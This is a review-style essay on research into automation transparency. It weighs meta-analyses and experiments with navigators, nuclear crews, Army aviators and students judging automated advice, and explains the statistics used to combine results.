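A meta-analysis averages the size of the effects, so a near miss still contributes to the result. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published one in 2023 that drew on 81 studies. They defined transparency broadly, as Wickens does elsewhere. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-supervised, gives these average effects of introducing transparency or increasing it:

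| | Overall | Routine tasks | Recovery from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these are standardised mean differences, the reduction in errors is large. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average person using a more transparent display would make fewer errors than about 84% of people using a less transparent one. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also report that Sargent and colleagues found a medium-sized improvement in speed and better situation awareness. Researchers commonly cite the meta-analysis and the narrative reviews to support the claim that transparency helps people use automation more accurately without adding to perceived workload.

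People also made fewer errors with transparency when recovering from a failure, the case that matters most to Wickens's argument, but the benefit was less than half as large as in routine work. Wickens's count of 12 favourable studies out of 15 is compatible with this, because a benefit can appear in most studies and still be modest. The overall figure for errors is very close to the figure for routine tasks, which suggests that studies of failure had little weight in it.

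The rise in dependence during failures is hard to interpret because these figures do not separate correct from incorrect advice. The lower error rate suggests that people did not follow the automation more often when it was wrong, but the two averages may come from different experiments.

### A stricter comparison

Rajabiyazdi (2023) took a stricter approach in a University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*. The search began with 660 articles on transparency in the "seeing into" sense and another 629 from reference lists. To qualify, an experiment had to assign people or conditions at random, involve uncertainty and vulnerability, and make one of several predefined comparisons. Of the 46 experiments that qualified, 38 measured trust, 30 task performance, 24 workload and 12 situation awareness.

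Rajabiyazdi pooled only task performance results, so this meta-analysis cannot show whether transparency adds to workload. The comparison that included ten experiments measured how performance changes when a display discloses one more type of information. With three types, A, B and C, it could include A against nothing, A and B against A alone, and all three against A and B.

The calculation begins by putting every result on a common scale. For an experiment with two equal groups and N people in total, researchers can recover the size of the standardised difference, d, from F, a test statistic that articles often report:

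d = 2√(F / N)

Suppose an experiment with 40 people reports F = 4. Then d is 2√(4/40), or 0.63, which is a medium to large effect. The result just misses the usual threshold for significance, so it would count as no effect in a vote count. In the meta-analysis, it counts as an effect of 0.63, and the imprecision of such a small study is measured by the variance v, which is roughly 4/N, or 0.1 here.

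The next step is to average the effects. One could assume that transparency has a single true effect and that studies differ only by chance. Rajabiyazdi instead used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one study to another. This is close to what Jamieson and Skraaning believe about transparency. If τ² is the variance of the true effects, each study gets the weight

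w = 1 / (v + τ²)

and the pooled average is

m = Σwd / Σw

Large studies still have more influence, but less than they would if there were only one true effect, because even a very large experiment provides much less evidence about other displays than about its own. With a single true effect, an experiment with 176 people would count almost 18 times as much as one with 10. If the true effects vary with a standard deviation τ of 0.4, it counts only about three times as much.

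Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* finds that its ten experiments do not support the conclusion that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies. This does not show that the average effect is zero. Suppose ten experiments had 40 people each, and the true effect varied between experiments with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.4. A pooled average of 0.3 would then have a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.62, so ten experiments would be too few to tell whether the average effect was zero or a substantial improvement.

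### What to expect from the next display

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average. To estimate how a single new display will perform, researchers calculate a prediction interval:

m ± t √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, which shrinks as researchers add studies. The multiplier t sets the width of the interval and is 2.31 for a 95% interval based on ten studies. The formula combines the uncertainty about the average with the real differences between displays, which more studies do not reduce.

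Suppose now that the pooled average is 0.4, with τ still at 0.4 and 40 people in every experiment:

| | 10 experiments | 100 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.08 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 95% prediction interval for a new display | −0.59 to 1.39 | −0.40 to 1.20 |
| Chance that a new display makes performance worse | 19% | 16% |

In both cases transparency reliably improves performance on average. Ninety more experiments make the average far more precise but hardly reduce the risk that the next display will do harm. To reduce that risk, researchers would have to find out what distinguishes good displays from bad ones, or the designer would have to test the new display before installing it.

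The prediction interval is itself uncertain, because ten studies give only a rough estimate of τ. It also applies only if the new display resembles those in the sample. Student experiments that added one type of information may be a poor guide to a control room that adds four.

### How the reviewers reached different verdicts

The choice of comparison alone can greatly change the average effect a review finds. If reasons, predictions and confidence information each improve performance by 0.3, a reviewer who compares each display with the next simplest one will find an average effect of 0.3, while a reviewer who compares the full display with one that has none of this information will find 0.9. Sargent and colleagues pooled studies that introduced transparency with studies that increased it, and Rajabiyazdi lists the basis of their comparisons as "not specified". The large average in one meta-analysis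 and the unclear result in the other may therefore partly reflect different amounts of added information.

The broader approach includes more studies, but its average is harder to apply. A designer cannot tell from a reduction in errors of 0.99 whether to add reasons, raw data or a training course. The narrow approach addresses a clearer question, but there are few experiments on it.

Missing data affect both approaches. A reviewer cannot calculate an effect size from an article that says only that a difference was "not significant". Such differences are usually small, so leaving them out tends to make the average too large. Rajabiyazdi lists incomplete and selective reporting among the limitations of the thesis. Van de Merwe and colleagues found the statistics in the 17 studies they reviewed so uneven that they decided against a quantitative comparison. One of those studies measured workload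 with two questionnaires but did not publish the results of either.

Publication bias works in the same direction. Researchers may not write up an experiment that found nothing, and journals may be less willing to accept it. With two groups of 20 people, a difference must be at least 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If only significant benefits were published, every experiment of that size in the literature would show an effect of at least 0.64, even if the true effect were 0.1. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias or the quality of the experiments. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out technical reports and other work without peer review, where unsuccessful experiments are more likely to appear.

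These biases usually exaggerate benefits, so they cannot easily explain why Rajabiyazdi did not find a reliable one. They do give reason to suspect that the true reduction in errors is smaller than 0.99. But if there were no real reduction, only a good deal of bias could produce an average that large, and the counts by van de Merwe and colleagues also suggest a benefit for decisions about automated advice.

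Patton and colleagues read the narrative reviews and the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues as showing that transparency usually improves performance, but they also list several experiments that found no improvement and one that suggests it may sometimes do harm. In their own experiment, 126 participants with usable data tried to identify a hostile ship with the help of an automated aid. The aid made them faster and more accurate, but explaining why it had picked a particular ship had little further effect.

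## Awareness and workload in studies of professional operators

Most of the experiments the reviewers counted used students or members of the public, and trained operators may react differently. Professionals may already know how to work out what the automation is doing, so a display that explains it may help them less. They may also find such a display easier to read, but they usually have more to attend to than a student with a single laboratory task.

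Three separate research programmes have tested ship navigators, licensed nuclear operators and US Army aviators on work related to their own jobs, and their published conclusions conflict. The navigators gained awareness without a heavier workload, the nuclear crews did better in two experiments but not in a third, and the aviators reportedly had more workload and less awareness with a transparent display. However, the aviators' scores do not support the researchers' conclusion, so the results conflict less than the published conclusions do.

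### Supervising an autonomous ship

Developers of autonomous ships expect people to supervise the ships remotely and take over when necessary. Van de Merwe (2023), in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, describes collision avoidance without navigators on board as a key unsolved problem. A remote supervisor has to judge whether the ship's assessment of the traffic is correct and its chosen manoeuvre is safe, whereas a navigator on the bridge judges the risk of a collision directly.

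In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret the output of a system that avoids collisions and groundings. The study used 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. The display came in four versions, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

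Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how the researchers designed the display. They observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what people need to know to avoid a collision, then developed the design in workshops with five navigators. They arranged the information in layers that follow the steps by which people process it. In their earlier review, van de Merwe and colleagues describe how a layered display on a ship might draw boxes around the objects the system has detected, label them by type, mark those that pose a collision risk, and highlight the best course among the options.

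More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic reduced awareness, increased workload and slowed comprehension whichever display the navigators used, with one exception. With more transparency, complex traffic no longer impaired the navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning, which falls under comprehension, the second of Endsley's three kinds of awareness. This is encouraging because a supervisor needs that understanding most in heavy traffic. Like any awareness score, though, it is weaker evidence that the navigators would have caught a dangerous manoeuvre.

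Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. This may help explain why their workload did not rise, because people can often keep their effort constant by working more slowly. A workload questionnaire can miss this extra time.

The delay matters more when the supervisor has less time. Suppose two ships approach head-on at 15 knots each and the reasoning takes ten extra seconds to read, during which the ships come about 150 metres closer. If they start six nautical miles apart, they will meet in 12 minutes, and the reading takes little more than 1% of that time. If they start half a nautical mile apart in a narrow channel, they will meet in one minute, and the reading takes a sixth of it. Van de Merwe and colleagues accordingly advise caution about using such displays when time is critical.

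### Automation in components and automation in charge

Nuclear operators already work with a great deal of automation, most of it in small devices. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) lists five kinds. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at that moment. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep the plant within its operating values, protections keep it within its safety limits, and programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order. Any of these can change the state of the plant without an operator doing anything.

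In their first two experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson made these devices more visible to licensed crews in a simulator of a whole plant. New displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component. Separate displays gave details of the controllers and programs, and the crews received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. The crews responded faster and detected problems better, which the reviewers counted as benefits, and their workload was lower in both experiments. They also achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence.

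Awareness improved only in the second experiment. In the first, the automation reported which equipment had failed but not why. In the second, some crews also heard the reason, and they reported better awareness than crews who heard only what had happened or heard nothing. Operators rated their own awareness on a questionnaire, which van de Merwe and colleagues suspect measures confidence more than awareness. Still, the crews who heard the reason responded faster, which suggests that they had learned something useful.

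The third experiment used a different kind of automation, an agent that carried out the operating procedures itself. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides describe what is evidently the same study, run in 2009. The agent took the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did the basic monitoring while everything worked normally. The operators stepped in when a system failed. In the transparent condition, they had two extra displays showing which part of the sequence the agent was executing, what it had done, what it would do next and any alerts.

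These displays did not improve the crews' awareness, achievement of goals or ratings of their own performance. Workload ratings did not change either, but the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. Skraaning and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing that transparency may overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. The unchanged workload ratings fit distraction better than overload, because operators who looked at the agent's displays instead of the plant could have missed deviations without feeling busier.

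The slides suggest two more possible reasons for the poor result. The operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so they had to get used to the agent as well as to its displays. The displays were also meant to help operators who had lost track of the process, and these operators may have had little need of that help. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the records for moments when operators had lost track and found 17 probable cases. After experts had examined these, the two researchers concluded that the performance losses they had expected from so much automation were absent.

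### An extra panel for Army aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues reach the least favourable conclusion in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. They tested 24 qualified Army aviators, who had flown nearly 2,600 hours on average. The adaptive automation took over tasks when the workload became too high and handed them back when it fell.

Each aviator did four tasks at once on one screen. They pressed a button within five seconds whenever one of four lights came on, and used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target. They also pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them near a set level, and retuned a radio when they heard instructions for their own callsign. The automation could do any of these tasks, but only about as well as a novice, so handing everything over would not have produced the best score.

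The system estimated the aviators' workload, rather than measuring it, using a model of how much simultaneous tasks interfere with each other. The model covered all 192 possible combinations of tasks. Because the researchers had scripted the session, the system could also estimate the workload five seconds ahead. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected the task whose automation would reduce workload the most.

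On the opaque display, the aviators saw only switches for the automation. The transparent display added a panel with a graph of estimated workload, the limits at which the system would act, and controls for adjusting its decisions. The panel showed why a task moved between the aviator and the automation, rather than how well the automation was doing it. Because the panel added control as well as information, the experiment did not test the effect of information alone.

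The researchers also varied who decided when to hand off a task. In voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In forced handoffs, the system made the change and the aviator could not prevent it. Every aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations of display and handoff.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload (p = .002, η² = .35) and that the opaque display gave better comprehension and projection (p = .005, η² = .29). Both would be large effects. They rank the opaque display with voluntary handoffs as the best combination and the transparent display with forced handoffs as the worst. But the averages they publish point to a different conclusion:

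| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload rating (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Workload rating during the task (1 to 10) | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Increase in pupil size over rest | 10.0% | 8.5% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score for responding to the lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
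| Communications score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

For the performance and awareness scores, higher is better. The workload ratings hardly differed between the two displays, and after correction for the number of tests, transparency had no significant effect on the ratings, pupil size or heart measure. Performance was clearly better with the transparent display on two measures, multitasking efficiency and responses to the lights. The average projection score more than doubled, from about 0.29 with the opaque display to 0.63 with the transparent one. Of the three awareness scores, only comprehension was better with the opaque display, at 0.78 against 0.70.

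The most likely explanation is that Vogl and colleagues misread scores whose signs they had reversed. They multiplied the performance scores by −1 so that a higher number would always mean more workload. Efficiencies of 0.63 and 0.80 became −0.63 and −0.80, so the lower efficiency now had the higher score. They then calculated the weighted combination of measures that best distinguished the displays. Reversed efficiency had a large positive weight, and the opaque sessions scored higher on the combination, as they would if the aviators had multitasked less efficiently with the opaque display. Vogl and colleagues took the high scores to mean better multitasking. In the analysis of awareness, projection had a negative weight and the opaque sessions again scored higher, which is consistent with worse projection in those sessions. The weights therefore agree with the averages in the table.

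The p-values come from tests on principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original measures. A significant result shows that the two displays produced different patterns of scores. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because reversing all its weights describes the data equally well, so only the individual measures can show which display was better.

The panel still seems to have taken attention from other tasks. Aviators looked back at the tracking and fuel tasks less often when the panel was on the screen. Vogl and colleagues treat frequent looks at these fast-changing tasks as a sign of awareness. But scores on the two tasks did not fall reliably, so the aviators seem to have managed with fewer looks.

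The handoff method had a clearer effect on comprehension than the display did. Aviators scored about 0.84 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. One comprehension question was about which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who had operated the switches themselves would find this easier to remember. The handoff method also affected the researchers' combined measure of trust, but the display did not.

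### Explaining what remains of the conflict

None of the three programmes gives good evidence that a transparent display made professionals feel busier. They disagree about other costs:

| | Operators' role | Where the added information appeared | Rated workload | Improved | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigators | Interpreting a system's decisions and plans | In the display they were interpreting | No increase | Awareness | Time to comprehend |
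| Nuclear crews, experiments 1 and 2 | Running the plant alongside automatic devices | Beside components, on separate displays and in messages | Lower | Speed, detection, goals; awareness in the second | No reported losses |
| Nuclear crews, experiment 3 | Watching an agent run the plant and helping when something failed | On two separate displays | No change | No reported gains | Detection and checking |
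| Aviators | Doing four tasks, with help from automation | On a separate panel on the same screen | No clear change | Projection, multitasking, responses to lights | Comprehension, looks at two tasks |

One possible explanation, which the studies only partly support, is that transparency helps until other duties compete for the same attention. This fits the results of the third nuclear experiment, in which the operators had to watch both the plant and the agent, and those for the navigators, whose task was to understand the system. But the crews in the first two nuclear experiments benefited even though they had a plant to run. The aviators had four tasks and responded to the lights better with the extra panel, although watching for the lights and reading the panel both required their eyes.

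The benefits of transparency also persist when people supervise more than one system. *The impacts of multi-agent quantity, type and transparency on mental workload* describes two simulations with automated assistants for assigning uncrewed vehicles and for holding a vessel in position. Adding more of these systems increased workload and reduced awareness, while making them more transparent reduced workload and increased awareness. Competing tasks probably limit how much information people can use, but their presence alone does not explain which displays failed.

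Another explanation is where the information appears. An operator who sees automatic activity displayed beside a valve can take in the valve's state and the reason for it in one look. If the reason is on another screen, the operator has to look away and then match it to the valve.

The third nuclear experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it, because it differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and the position of the displays. The agent's actions also covered the whole plant, so they could not be shown beside any single component. The earlier experiments had also used some separate displays, without apparent harm. The aviators' panel was separate from their tasks too, yet it was still associated with better projection.

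To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show the same information in both positions for both kinds of automation. If position explains the difference, crews working with the plant-wide agent should detect more deviations once its activity appears within the ordinary plant displays, whereas moving the information should have little effect if the kind of automation is the cause. The answer would affect what designers do next, since moving a display is much easier than giving up an agent.

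Time pressure could explain why the navigators' slower comprehension did no apparent harm while the nuclear crews missed events, but none of the three programmes varied time pressure on its own. Complex traffic makes a situation harder to understand without necessarily leaving less time to understand it. The aviators had only five seconds to respond to each light, and they scored better on that task with the panel, so extra information does not always hurt performance under a deadline. However, they could respond to the lights without having read the panel, whereas a navigator who wants to check a manoeuvre before approving it has to read the reasoning first.

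The aviators' physiological measures did not show any extra effort that the workload ratings might have missed. If anything, their pupils widened less with the transparent display. The researchers had allowed for differences in screen brightness by recording half of the resting measurement with each display. The heart measure showed no significant difference.

The samples were small enough that moderate increases in workload could have gone unnoticed among both the aviators and the navigators. Even when every participant tries both displays, an experiment with 24 people has an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the average change is about 0.6 times the standard deviation of individual changes. With 34 people, the figure is about 0.5. The drawbacks that did appear were slower comprehension, missed deviations and fewer looks at other tasks, and measuring workload alone would have missed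 all of them.

The last explanation is that transparency helps people judge a proposal more than it helps them monitor a system that is already acting. Someone who has to approve a decision can use the reasons immediately, while someone who only monitors has to keep reading in case a reason becomes relevant. Tatasciore and colleagues found that students who judged recommended vehicles reported slightly less workload with the fuller display, and the earlier review by van de Merwe and colleagues is also consistent with this explanation.

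These comparisons involve different people and displays. The aviators provide a better test because the same people used the same panel in both roles. In a voluntary handoff, the aviator accepts or declines a proposal, while in a forced handoff the aviator has to keep track of what the system has done. The panel reduced comprehension by 0.13 with forced handoffs but by only 0.03 with voluntary ones, and the interaction between display and handoff was statistically significant (p = .042).

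The pattern was reversed for projection, where the panel raised the score by 0.51 with forced handoffs and by 0.18 with voluntary ones (p = .012). Perhaps the workload forecast was more useful to aviators who could not stop the system and wanted to know what it would do next. The operator's role affected which kind of awareness the display helped or harmed, so the result does not support a simple rule that transparency suits proposals but not monitoring. Role is the only one of the five explanations that any of the three programmes tested directly.

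Training complicates all these comparisons. The aviators were experienced pilots, but they were new to these tasks and had only one short practice run with each combination. The nuclear operators knew their plant but were new to the agent. An operator who has used a panel for a year may need only a glance to read it, or may have stopped looking at it. Vogl and colleagues recommend further tests in more realistic simulators and in aircraft, and mention that trust may need longer to develop. Skill at reading a transparent display probably does too.

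### Information on demand

Vogl and colleagues advise designers to keep displays opaque during demanding operations and to provide explanations on request, in quieter phases of a mission or in training. Miller similarly holds that people should study the automation before and after a mission. Vogl and colleagues also recommend that handoffs normally be voluntary and that forced ones be kept for emergencies such as an imminent collision. They say a forced handoff should come with a clear justification and a quick way for the pilot to retake control.

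The advice about displays rests mainly on the conclusion that the transparent panel increased workload, but the aviators' scores do not support that conclusion. The experiment also did not include a display that aviators could open on demand. The other two programmes give some support to on-demand displays. If reading the reasons slows navigators down, it makes sense to let them skip the reasons when a ship is close. Keeping separate displays closed until someone needs them may also help if those displays draw operators away from the plant.

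With on-demand information, operators have to know when to ask. Suppose a system makes 200 decisions in a shift, two of them wrong, and the operator asks for the reasons 20 times. If the operator is no more likely to ask when the system is wrong, the chance of seeing the reasons for at least one of the wrong decisions is only about one in five. On-demand information therefore works best when something else makes the operator suspicious. A pilot who does not know that a system like MCAS exists will not ask what it is doing. Tatasciore and colleagues found that students who could choose their own level of transparency used the automation no more accurately than students with a fixed level.

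A designer could compromise by always showing what the automation is doing and explaining it only when the operator asks. The aviators' "opaque" display already worked somewhat like this, with coloured switches that showed which task the system proposed to take over or return. The experiment compared a little information with a lot, so its results don't support hiding the automation completely.

Defenders of transparency would probably blame the unfavourable results on poor displays. The aviators had to interpret a graph of their estimated workload in a separate panel, when a marker on each task might have given them the information they needed. The nuclear operators received two more screens in a room that already had many. The navigators' display, by contrast, was based on observations and workshops with people who did the job. Van de Merwe and colleagues say their favourable conclusion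 depends on adequate display design, and warn that designers should consider how to fit the information into the displays operators already use.

The reply is plausible, but its supporters could use it to explain away any result if the only sign of a poor display is that it failed. They would need to say in advance what makes a display adequate, such as how long an operator needs to read it or how far the eyes must travel from the main task. Skraaning and Jamieson, who already prefer testing prototypes to applying general rules, could accept most of the reply. Prototype tests would also have to check what trained operators overlook while reading the display.

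## Whether operators judge automated advice better or accept it more often

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have run a long series of experiments in which students choose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of automated advice that is sometimes wrong. In most of them, students with a more transparent display accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice.

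### Inside the vehicle task

The weights given to speed, stealth and fuel make some missions harder than others. In an easy mission, with weights such as 80%, 10% and 10%, only the score with the largest weight matters. In a harder one, with weights such as 40%, 40% and 20%, the better vehicle is the one with the better score on two of the three.

Each map shows four conditions, such as rain or traffic, with a number beside each showing how much it adds to or subtracts from a score. The student can ignore conditions that are not on a vehicle's path. After accepting the aid's Plan A or choosing the other vehicle, the student learns whether the aid was right and whether their own decision was right.

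The aid makes two kinds of error. It can overlook a condition, as in the earlier example of the missed rain, or it can include the condition but miscalculate its effect. Suppose speed and stealth each carry 40% of the weight and fuel carries 20%. Vehicle 1 is faster and vehicle 2 is harder to discover, so the choice depends on fuel. Vehicle 1 would burn 40 units and vehicle 2 would burn 46, but a storm on vehicle 1's path adds 14, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. An aid that adds only 4 for the storm will calculate 44 for vehicle 1 and recommend it.

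With the sparse display, a student has to add 14 to 40 and compare the result with 46. On the fuller display, the storm symbol and the figure 4 appear above vehicle 1's fuel bar, and the bar contains the total, 44. A student can find the error by comparing the 4 with the 14 on the map.

Either error also affects the rest of the fuller display. The graph outlines vehicle 1's fuel bar in green, and the table labels vehicle 1 "better" on fuel, so only the map contradicts the recommendation.

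### Better recognition of correct advice

The clearest results come from the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which 131 students each completed 100 missions with each display. The aid was right 75% of the time. Half the students also saw how confident the aid was, which made no overall difference. The share of right decisions below is calculated from the two rates listed above it.

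| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Right decisions overall | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time taken for a right decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

If the students had only become more willing to agree, they would have accepted more wrong advice too. The signal detection model predicts that if their sensitivity had stayed the same while the hit rate rose from 86% to 91%, the correct rejection rate would have fallen from 72% to about 63%. It did not fall, so the students became better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. But nearly all the benefit came from accepting more correct advice. Per 100 recommendations, they wrongly rejected almost four fewer correct ones and caught an average of only 0.25 more wrong ones.

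Before they had the aid, the same students chose the right vehicle in 83% of their practice missions. They were right about as often with the aid and the sparse display, so the aid seems to have helped them little until they could see its reasoning. The comparison is rough because each student did only 20 practice missions and was still learning the task.

Bhaskara, Loft and others found a much worse result in 2021. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, when transparency was higher, participants in that experiment rejected less of the wrong advice, were more inclined to agree and became worse at telling correct advice from wrong. The persuasion argument predicts this outcome, which shows that the 2024 result does not hold for every display of this kind.

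### When the aid is more or less reliable

Operators may check a reliable aid too little, or distrust a poor one so much that they reject good advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether transparency could correct both tendencies. They gave 193 people an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. One display showed the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and a fuller one also showed how the aid had adjusted those scores for the conditions.

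With the less informative display, people using the 65% reliable aid had a much lower hit rate than people using the 90% reliable aid. With the fuller display, the hit rate hardly depended on the aid's reliability. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency eliminated the extra disuse that an unreliable aid causes.

However, their definition of a hit was unusually strict. Accepting a correct plan counted as a hit only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's figures were accurate. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better checking of the figures rather than greater acceptance of correct advice. Better checking is still useful because it gives people better grounds for their decisions.

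The fuller display did not help people catch a reliable aid's mistakes, but it did not noticeably hinder them either. With the 90% reliable aid, people with the fuller display rejected 65% of the wrong advice, and people with the other display rejected 67%. With the 65% reliable aid and the fuller display, people rejected 76%. The rates for the 90% reliable aid are imprecise because it gave faulty information on only about 12 of its 120 missions, and some of those faults did not affect the recommendation.

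Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the fuller display less closely when the aid was reliable, as the SEEV model would predict. People using the reliable aid with the fuller display also made correct decisions fastest, which is consistent with less careful checking. But the graphs could also have made checking quicker, and only a record of what people looked at would show which explanation is right.

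### Deadlines, second tasks and higher stakes

Operators often have to decide quickly. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. The shorter deadline made them less accurate and increased their workload. More transparency improved accuracy overall but did not offset the effects of the shorter deadline.

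A display can improve accuracy without protecting people from time pressure. Suppose a shorter deadline lowers accuracy from 84% to 76% with a sparse display and from 88% to 80% with a fuller one. The fuller display raises accuracy by four points under either deadline, but accuracy still falls by eight points with both displays when the deadline is shorter. If the fuller display protected people from time pressure, their accuracy would fall by less than eight points when they used it.

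In 2023, Tatasciore and two colleagues found much the same when participants also had to do a task that the automation did not help with. Transparency made their use of the advice more accurate, mainly by raising the hit rate, but did not offset the harm done by the second task. If reading the fuller display took more attention than it saved, we would expect it to hinder participants in these busier conditions, but neither experiment found that it did. The experiments also give no reason to expect that transparency will make up for the effects of overload on an operator.

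In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) varied how much money depended on each decision. Participants could check an automated aid's advice with a calculator but incurred a penalty for doing so. When more money was at stake, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

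More transparency did not improve participants' accuracy or change their workload, but they checked the advice less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. It is a benefit if the display had already given participants the answer they would otherwise have calculated, but participants who simply trusted the aid's arithmetic would also have checked less. The unchanged accuracy suggests that the reduced checking did little harm overall, although overall accuracy is a poor measure of how participants handled wrong advice if most of the advice is correct.

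### Letting operators choose the display

If people ignore explanations that are always on the screen, they might pay more attention to ones they have asked for. Asking for an explanation suggests that a person expects it to be useful, and people process information more thoroughly when they expect that. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea, which they call adaptable transparency, in two experiments published in 2025, both with an aid that was right 80% of the time.

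In the first experiment, 73 students had six seconds to look at each mission before the vehicles' scores and the aid's advice appeared. They rated how difficult each mission seemed. In one block of 50 missions, they then chose between the sparse and the fuller display, and in another block of 100, the researchers assigned the two displays in random order. A label marked each mission as low or high risk, and mistakes on high-risk missions reduced the student's bonus more.

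The students chose the fuller display on 39% of missions, although choosing it carried no penalty and did not clutter the screen. Twelve students never chose it and four always did. They tended to choose it for missions that looked hard. On average, they rated the difficulty of the missions they did with the fuller display at 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for those they did with the sparse display. The risk label did not significantly affect their choice.

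The students' hit rate was 88% with the sparse display, 92% with the fuller one and 91% when they could choose. With a choice, they used the fuller display on fewer than half of the missions but still gained most of the improvement in accepting correct advice. Sensitivity and the correct rejection rate did not differ significantly, though the correct rejection rate was lowest with the fuller display. c fell from −0.30 with the sparse display to −0.48 with the fuller one and −0.42 with a choice. In this experiment, unlike the one in 2024, the students may simply have become more willing to agree.

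Risk did not affect accuracy either, although the financial incentive was of the same kind as in the calculator experiment. Perhaps higher stakes matter more when people have a tool for checking the advice. The preview may also have given students so much of what they needed that the fuller display added little.

A second experiment with 88 students was closer to the group's earlier work. Tatasciore and colleagues removed the preview and the risk labels and gave each display its own block of 50 missions. In the block with a choice, the sparse display appeared first and students could open the fuller one at any time, so they could read the recommendation before deciding whether they wanted the reasons. The first experiment had not allowed this.

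The students opened the fuller display on 43% of missions, bringing the average over both experiments to 41%. This time 21 students never opened it and 12 always did. Compared with the sparse display, the hit rate was again higher with the fuller display and slightly higher when students could choose. Neither the correct rejection rate nor sensitivity (p = .07) changed significantly.

Neither experiment found that the fuller display, or a choice of display, reliably improved sensitivity. One likely reason the choice did not help is that students used it to deal with difficult missions, and difficulty is a poor guide to whether the advice is wrong. An aid can overlook rain on an easy mission as well as on a hard one. Students may also have misjudged how well they could manage without the reasons. In an earlier experiment by Vered and colleagues, participants asked for more transparency on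 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, and were about as accurate.

The experiments cannot show whether students did better on the missions for which they chose the fuller display. Students chose it for harder missions, and some chose it far more often than others, so comparing missions with and without it would mix the effect of the display with the effects of mission difficulty and student ability. Choosing may also take some effort. Workload ratings were higher when students had a choice in the first experiment, but not in the second, which measured workload after every mission.

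### Six experiments combined

Because the fuller display itself had not reliably improved sensitivity, Tatasciore and colleagues combined the two new experiments with four of the group's earlier ones. Like Rajabiyazdi, they used a random-effects model. These are the average effects of the fuller display compared with the sparse one:

| Outcome | Experiments included | Average effect of the fuller display |
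|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 6 | Higher |
| Correct rejection rate | 6 | No significant change |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 6 | Higher |
| Bias, c | 6 | Further towards agreeing |
| Time taken for a right decision | 5 | Shorter |
| Workload rating | 5 | Lower |

The combined analysis also changes how to read the second of the 2025 experiments. A test of all three displays together had found no significant difference in sensitivity, so the researchers did not compare the sparse and fuller displays directly. They made that comparison in the combined analysis, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement excluded zero. That leaves the first experiment, which used a preview and mixed the displays at random, as the exception.

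Students may also need practice before the fuller display helps. In the last of the second experiment's three blocks, people using the fuller display had higher sensitivity than people using the sparse one, by a medium-sized margin. There was no difference in the first block. These comparisons involve only about 30 people per display, so they are much less certain than the combined result. But if practice does matter, two-hour experiments may underestimate how much a transparent display helps someone who uses it every day.

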